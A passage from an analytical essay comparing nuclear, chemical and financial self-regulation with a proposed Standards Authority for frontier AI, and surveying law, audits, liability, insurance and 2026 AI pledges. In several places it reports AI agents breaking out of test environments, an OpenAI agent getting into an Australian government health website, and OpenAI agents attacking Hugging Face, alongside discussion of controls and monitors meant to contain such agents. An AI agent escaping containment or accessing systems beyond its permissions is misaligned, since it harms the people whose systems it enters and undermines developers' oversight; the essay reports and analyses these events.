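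An example with invented numbers shows why this gives firms a reason to watch one another. Suppose an industry has four firms. A safety measure costs a firm $10 million and lowers its chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that firm $800 million and each of its three rivals $300 million. The measure is worth only $8 million to the firm, so the firm skips it (in the earlier notation, *s* is 8 and *c* is 10). But the measure is also worth $3 million to each rival, so the rivals would gain by spending up to $9 million between them on pressure. Pressure worth slightly more than $2 million to the firm would be enough to make it adopt the measure.

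Each rival would prefer the other two to apply the pressure, so they have a reason to set up a joint body and share the burden. But the body won't necessarily make anyone safer. Firms lose trust only when the public hears about an accident, so they could also protect themselves by advertising or by keeping incidents quiet. Pressure from rivals is a form of *r*, the outside reward, so it needn't change anyone's convictions.

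### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed much of the accident on poor training and management, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title reflects the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

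INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team of about twenty people, including engineers on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks watching operators work, checking maintenance and interviewing staff. INPO then sends the utility's chief executive a confidential report and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

Rees writes that INPO's president then read out the ratings to the chief executives at the institute's annual conference. Those with good plants were admired by people they had known for years, while those with bad plants sat through the meeting embarrassed. These executives could order repairs and replace managers, which most delegates to a standards committee cannot do.

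The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. As its owners, the members share the cost of one another's accidents.

INPO was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much that power mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for several years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company that its management needed fundamental change, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. Peer pressure alone had failed, but it helped to remove the people in charge once the plant was closed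 and losing money.

INPO also had ways of changing what people thought was right. Many of its early leaders came from the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought its strict discipline. INPO accredited the utilities' training courses. Utilities also lent it engineers, who spent a year or more inspecting other companies' plants before returning to their employers. This is a more promising way to bring norms into a company than sending a delegate to committee meetings. Rees concluded that the industry had developed a morality of its own, in which executives felt answerable to one another for safety.

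His evidence came largely from people inside the industry, who had reason to think well of it. The operating record did improve a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the mid-1990s. But every utility had joined INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) partly tests whether the norms survived a change in incentives. Around the turn of the century, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation and found no sign that safety suffered, and some signs that it improved. This is mildly encouraging, but a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly has no power to sell, so the new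 owners had a strong commercial reason to avoid many of the events she counted.

Peer inspection did not catch everything, either. Both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, following a Canadian programme. Members had to commit to codes on preventing pollution, avoiding accidents, transporting chemicals safely and talking to their neighbours. The codes mostly prescribed management practices and did not set limits on emissions. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which didn't publish the individual results. Executives met to discuss how they were doing, so there was some peer pressure,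 but nobody inspected the plants on the association's behalf.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They tracked members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions reported by factories. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The industry's trade association had not expelled any member for breaking the programme's codes.

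Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion with a different design in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To account for dirtier firms being keener to join, they used the pollution-related characteristics of each firm's other plants to predict whether it was a member, then used that prediction to estimate how membership affected the plant's pollution. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

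The method assumes that a firm's other plants affect pollution at a given plant only through the firm's membership in Responsible Care. If bad managers at headquarters let every plant deteriorate, the assumption fails and the estimate is too high. Even so, it is hard to read either study as evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which used data on 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per hundred plants a year, or 69.3 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. Such accidents are rare, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

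These results make sense given who suffers from each kind of harm. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, may kill its staff and attracts news coverage, so *s* is large and rivals have good reason to care. Lawful emissions of a toxic chemical cost the firm almost nothing and rarely attract attention. Members therefore had strong selfish reasons to apply the code to accidents but weak ones to apply it to pollution. If the programme had taught managers to care about the public for its own sake, we would expect at least some improvement in pollution too.

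Responsible Care may even have reduced the pressure to cut pollution, because a member could point to the programme when neighbours or politicians complained. Neither study measured motives, so this is only one possible explanation for the increase.

### What outside auditors changed

In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and publishing results for individual companies. Members could no longer rely only on self-assessment, and the association had firmer grounds for disciplining those that ignored the codes. Like ISO 14001 audits, the new audits checked the management system, not how much a plant polluted. The studies above stop in 2001 at the latest, so their results apply to the older programme.

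Whether audits help depends partly on who hires the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the eligible group, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. However, the state regulator used the reports, so factories had reason to fear the regulator if an honest auditor caught them. An industry body that certifies auditors but lets companies choose and pay them would omit the experiment's random assignment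 and central payment.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the industry, oversees American brokerage firms and has much more power than INPO. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, and FINRA can fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A barred broker can't keep trading under another association's code. FINRA is therefore a good model for enforcing rules, but weak evidence that competitors can police one another without the state.

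### From the Frontier Model Forum to a Standards Authority

AI developers began with a much milder body, the Frontier Model Forum. In their 2023 launch statement, Anthropic and the other founders gave it four aims: to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with outsiders and support the use of AI on large social problems. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, also promised technical evaluations and a public library of solutions. The Forum has since funded safety research and published technical reports, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It doesn't inspect or rate its members.

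In 2026, the AI industry had the kind of shock that had prompted the nuclear and chemical industries to act. The *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly review by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had broken out of test environments. The Standards Authority originated in this period. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA.

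On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for outside evaluators with permanent access to the companies, common safety standards among frontier developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could agree on standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

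OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported that the companies were still only considering a self-regulatory body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

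Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the federal plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

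The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, such as those in their frontier safety frameworks
- certifying independent auditors

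The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group was considering former officials from both parties, including Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, to lead the Authority. It was also considering Beth Barnes of METR and the safety researcher Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, but hadn't yet approached all the candidates. Barnes and Christiano would give the Authority some credibility with safety researchers, who might otherwise suspect it of being a public relations exercise.

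Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The Authority could cover them later if their models reached a threshold that it would set. The reported plan doesn't mention Chinese developers, though a serious accident with a Chinese model could damage trust in American ones.

In early December 2026 the Authority still appeared to be only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch, but neither the companies nor any established news outlet seems to have confirmed it. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were still arguing for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals are making comparable ones.

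A delay in creating the Authority could make its work on auditors harder. Under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may therefore choose their auditors before the Authority exists to certify any.

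### Pachocki's common limits

INPO could compare plants because they all counted things like emergency shutdowns. AI developers have no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by how well they predict text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.69, which is roughly ln 2, means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

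OpenAI published its models' scores on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Once scores fell to around 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

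Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone could be a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A limit agreed in 2028 might therefore come too late. Sam Altman backed the idea and said it could further the goals of the White House accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins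 OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Companies are hard to compare by this measure. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 1,000 for each. If the first company's system divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,600, their models score 0.80 and about 0.63 respectively. With a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could carry on, although their models predict the passage equally well.

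The companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need to use the same text. OpenAI won't want to give rivals its private code, and a public sample could end up in someone's training data.

A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later stages that teach it to reason and act. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, even though the models came out almost three years apart and the later one was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress, so regulation would have to rely heavily on Pachocki's "other measurements".

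Publishing the scores is some evidence, though weak, that OpenAI cares about common limits. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands. But no other developer had published comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a limit of, say, 0.70 would hold OpenAI back or mainly stop rivals from catching up.

### Barriers to entry and antitrust law

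Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, resisted Amodei's request for a waiver. Fladgate reports that Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". A company digs a moat by making it harder for competitors to enter its market. If the Authority requires months of tests by approved auditors, Google can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. Li writes that some people in the industry also worry that open-model developers would have little say in the standards.

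A company has used a safety standards body against a competitor before. In the early 1970s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the main safety code for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He helped arrange a letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. The society had not set out to harm the competitor, but it had let an interested member use its authority.

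The developers can reply that their threshold would exempt small companies, because only the most capable models would need assessment. The exemption helps only while the threshold stays above the models that start-ups build. It doesn't help an open-model developer whose model crosses the threshold, since a test of the original is little evidence about versions that strangers have modified. Giving such developers seats on the committee would reduce the risk of abuse, though they would bring commercial interests of their own.

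A narrow waiver could let companies agree on how to test for or report an escaped agent, but not on prices or customers. Antitrust law already leaves competitors considerable room to write technical standards, so the waiver matters most for agreements to slow down. Under Pachocki's limits, competitors would agree not to improve their products beyond a certain point, which is much closer to what antitrust law normally forbids.

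A past case also supports Ferguson. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the introduction of better equipment, by agreeing not to compete to install it first. They settled without admitting guilt. An AI agreement could cause similar delays if companies promised to wait for one another before adopting a costly safeguard. A government agency could reduce this danger by reviewing the agreement in advance and letting it expire after a year or two.

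Mark Zuckerberg argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. He may be right about harms that fall mostly on the developer. But in the example of four firms, a sensible firm skipped a measure that was worth more to the industry than it cost, even without counting harm to the public. Elon Musk's suggestion that competing laboratories test one another's models before release addresses this problem more directly.

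### What happens to a member that breaks the rules?

Stan notes that the companies hadn't set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Copying FINRA's structure without the law behind it doesn't provide those powers. Bill Gates was among those who said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, more cynically, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation.

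A lack of legal power need not be fatal, since INPO had none either. But it had the insurer, the chief executives' meeting and the NRC. The Authority as planned is a mixture of the nuclear and chemical cases:

| | INPO | Responsible Care before outside audits | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Every US nuclear operator | Many large chemical firms | Three founders; other membership undecided |
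| **Competition between members** | Little at first | Strong | Very strong |
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The company itself | Third-party testers and certified auditors |
| **Who learns the results** | All the chief executives | The trade association | Undecided |
| **Penalties** | Shame before peers, higher premiums | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered by 2000 | Not set out |
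| **Government behind it** | NRC, which can close a plant | Environmental and workplace regulators | None in the plan; one agency tests some models |

The plan already provides for better checks than the original Responsible Care did. Certified auditors using agreed tests would be harder to satisfy than a self-assessment form. Incident reports would also help, because companies can put pressure on a careless rival only if they know what it has done.

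It covers much less of its industry than INPO does. Three companies can watch one another closely, but their reputations also depend on Meta, xAI and developers in China. If an outsider causes a disaster, the three will lose trust even though they paid for safeguards. Responsible Care had the same gap, because its members' sales and reputations depended partly on chemical firms that had never signed the codes.

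Competition may be the greatest obstacle. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a body like INPO. But it warned that nuclear utilities had been able to share information because they didn't compete, whereas oil companies guarded their technology. AI developers are more like the oil companies. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn how to prevent an agent from escaping, and also how to train a better model. Hausman's results suggest that peer inspection can survive once members begin to compete, but the nuclear industry had built up nearly twenty years of trust by then.

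The companies could start with tests that reveal less to rivals. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models for problems such as flattering users or cooperating with misuse, then published the results. A tester doesn't need to know how a rival built a model to find out whether the model helps someone make a weapon. But these tests show little about a company's internal security or how it supervises agents that only its staff use.

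Independent inspectors could cover those areas, but the inspections would lose some of the effect that INPO's had on its members. Engineers who inspected other plants for INPO returned to their own having seen better practice and met colleagues whose opinion they valued. An auditor from a specialist firm takes those lessons to her next client, and the developer's staff meet her only as an examiner. If the Authority wants to change what engineers believe as well as what they do, it could let safety staff from one developer join inspections of another, with strict limits on what information they may share with their employer.

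At Peach Bottom, utility executives accepted a peer organisation telling a company that its leaders had failed, because they thought their own plants were at stake and because the NRC had already closed Peach Bottom. The case suggests that similar policing among AI developers would require Google and Anthropic, for example, to back an inspector who told OpenAI's board that its chief executive was the problem. OpenAI's directors would first wonder whether their competitors were trying to weaken the company rather than make it safer.

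## Law, procurement and liability behind voluntary standards

Few standards bodies have the backing of a regulator that can close a plant, as INPO did. Ignoring a standard can still become expensive if a legislature cites it in a law, a customer writes it into a contract, or a judge uses it to decide whether a company was careless. Cihon's proposal relies on outside institutions like these to enforce standards.

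A developer that complies for these reasons is responding to *r*, the outside reward in the earlier formula, and may think no better of the norm than before.

### Standards in American and Australian law

Lawmakers can require companies to follow a private standard. American states did this with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, so a factory owner who ignored the code could be breaking the law. Such a law usually names a particular edition, which stays in force until the state updates the reference, even if the society has since improved the code. This delay would be a serious drawback for a standard on testing AI models. If the law instead refers to the current edition, a private committee can change companies' legal duties without a legislative vote.

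California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is less direct. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they have incorporated national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice. They choose which standards to use, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. The penalty discourages decoupling, in which a developer publishes a framework but doesn't follow it. It also makes a demanding framework legally riskier than a vague one, so lawyers have a reason to remove commitments before publication.

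Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Auditors need criteria, and if a statute doesn't specify them, auditors will probably use a published standard. An audit law can therefore give force to a standard even if the law doesn't mention it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. That protection would be valuable enough to tempt developers to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would help to exclude dishonest auditors, but developers could still choose and pay their own auditors from it, and the experiment in Gujarat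 suggests that this matters a great deal.

Australia plans to skip the voluntary stage. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for every frontier AI company operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
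- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government promised "significant penalties" but published no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier AI company. Most of the duties resemble what leading developers have already promised in their own frameworks, so the law might have more effect on companies that never published one.

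On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. It accepted them all, including one to explore limits on how the authorities may use what a company tells them about an incident. Without such limits, a developer that promptly reports an escaped agent may be supplying evidence against itself. If the limits are too broad, a developer could avoid liability for every failure by reporting it. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of the new standards didn't mention this protection.

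### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU gives some standards legal weight without making them compulsory. The AI Act sets broad requirements, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the technical detail. Consultants check whether a finished standard reflects the law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the systems of a company that follows it "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements it covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*).

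A company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs a quality management system under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which classes such software as high-risk. The company can design its own system, but must then convince the authorities that it is good enough. If the company follows the harmonised standard instead, the authorities must start by assuming that the system complies. This saves the company legal fees and lets it enter the market with less uncertainty.

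So far only EN 18286, a quality management standard, offers a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't earn the presumption. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

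The remaining harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Hennessy and Mügge count 40 JTC 21 projects published or under way in late 2025, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards.

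The European Union postponed parts of the Act partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delayed standards in a recital as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendments postponed the rules for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Any company that dislikes a rule therefore has a reason to let the drafting drag on, although there is no evidence that JTC 21's members did so deliberately.

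Legal force also changes the argument inside a committee, because delegates have to ask whether a paragraph will satisfy the Commission's consultants as well as whether it will make a system safer. The Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard, or write common specifications itself if the standards bodies don't deliver. Hennessy and Mügge warn that using these powers could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. On 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

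None of this yet helps a frontier developer show that its general-purpose models comply. Article 40 would allow a presumption of conformity for these models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them.

### The Code of Practice

The EU uses a code of practice for general-purpose models instead. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, consulted about a thousand participants and finished in July 2025 after roughly ten months. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. Under it, they write a safety framework, test for risks such as loss of control, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

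The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included 26 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta still has to obey the Act, as does xAI on transparency and copyright, but they have to show that they comply without relying on the code. The European Commission said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. Signatories get a more predictable regulator but not the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

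xAI's choice is harder to explain by convenience than Meta's, because the safety chapter is arguably the most demanding of the three. But xAI also objected to the copyright chapter, and signing one chapter may have been a cheap way to avoid looking like Meta. Nor did a standards body teach the signatories these norms. The safety chapter draws heavily on frameworks that several of them had already published.

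### Trade rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules put pressure on governments to follow international standards, and governments may pass that pressure on to firms. Hennessy and Mügge note that the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells members to base their technical regulations on these standards. In 2002 Peru won a WTO case against the EU, which had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines although an international food standard permitted others.

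A developer benefits if countries adopt similar requirements, because it can prepare one set of evidence for all of them. But it loses nothing directly by ignoring an international standard, because the agreement binds states and only states can bring a case.

The WTO duty to use international standards is also limited. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. The WTO agreement that imposes the duty covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet is probably a service. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing.

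It also matters who wrote the standard. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the appeal judges held that a body that countries could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body for this purpose. A group of three American AI developers would presumably fail the same test. SC 42 has a much better claim because it is open to national standards bodies everywhere. Although it is slower, it has an advantage here that the Standards Authority would lack.

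### Government contracts

A government can require a standard of its suppliers without imposing it on anyone else. American agencies generally buy cloud services only from companies that meet security controls published by NIST. A developer that doesn't meet such conditions loses access to a very large customer but can still sell to everybody else.

However, contractors may claim to comply without doing so. The US Defense Department required suppliers that handled sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard, but largely relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2021, MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. The next year, a consultant hired by the company put the true score at −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its score until 2023, after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims. The department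 has since begun to require outside assessments for many contracts.

A buyer can also use its power against a safety norm. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well. The refusal is better evidence of conviction than any certificate in this history, because the company kept a rule while a powerful customer punished it for doing so, although it also won admirers among researchers and the public. But Anthropic had written the limits itself, so the case doesn't show that a standards body can persuade a developer to accept a norm.

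### Negligence

A voluntary standard can affect an AI developer that never agreed to it, because someone injured by an AI system may sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The developer's lawyers can offer compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of care, and if the developer didn't comply, the injured person's lawyers can ask why.

Courts don't have to accept an industry's own view of what is reasonable. In March 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, AI developers who write a weak standard for themselves can't be sure it will protect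 them from liability.

Liability can make a developer take account of harm to others. In the earlier four-firm example, a measure that cost $10 million was worth only $8 million to the firm, because it cut the chance of an accident that would cost the firm $800 million by one percentage point. If victims could also win $600 million from the firm in court, the measure would be worth $14 million, and the firm would adopt it out of self-interest.

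Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If an accident did $50 billion of damage and the developer was worth $20 billion, victims couldn't recover the other $30 billion, and the developer would have no financial reason to prevent that part of the damage. It may also be impossible to prove which model caused the harm, or that the missing safeguard would have prevented it.

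Fear of lawsuits can discourage candour too. If an engineer writes that her team skipped a recommended test, a plaintiff could use the document as evidence, so a cautious lawyer may ask her to raise such things by phone instead. European law makes such documents less important in some cases. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Courts will still consider whether the product met the relevant safety requirements.

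### Insurance

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to care whether a standard works. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and did much to spread safer designs. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s.

An insurer could offer a developer a lower premium for meeting a standard, or refuse to cover a developer that doesn't. It could also refuse to cover the developer's customers, which might hurt the developer more. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A bank that can't insure its chatbot may insist on a certified model if that restores the cover.

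Insurers learned which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models helping someone build a weapon or escaping their developer's control. Insurers could price ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund, long before they could price these harms. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers generally do less to reduce risk than their supporters suppose, partly because it can be easier to exclude a danger or charge more for it than to reduce it. A rich developer can also do without insurance.

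### Pledges made before presidents and a king

Between September and December 2026, politicians and a monarch obtained three sets of promises from AI developers. These promises have more prestige than a standards committee's vote, but much less legal backing than the EU's rules.

The White House accord of 29 September has the clearest deadlines. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce controls to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

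That wording leaves room for failure. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. The administration has other ways to reward or punish these firms, such as contracts and export licences, so they may take the deadlines seriously anyway. However, a requirement to hire an auditor does little to specify what the auditor must find.

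The Paris call of 9 November is broader. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations as signatories. The companies include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit. They also promised to develop and follow common technical standards, which could give standards bodies more work. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French president's office said a public directory would include non-sensitive test results, but gave no timetable or penalties.

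The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at a Scottish country house in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international discussions, coordinated the drafting. The ten principles call for rigorous tests of capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm, and for human responsibility in decisions to kill, convict or deny medical care. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) reports that the document isn't intended to prescribe a system of regulation.

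| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others |
| **Governments** | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Representatives helped with the drafting |
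| **Notable absences** | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | US and Chinese governments; Google, Meta | Meta, xAI and Chinese developers not among those LaCasse names |
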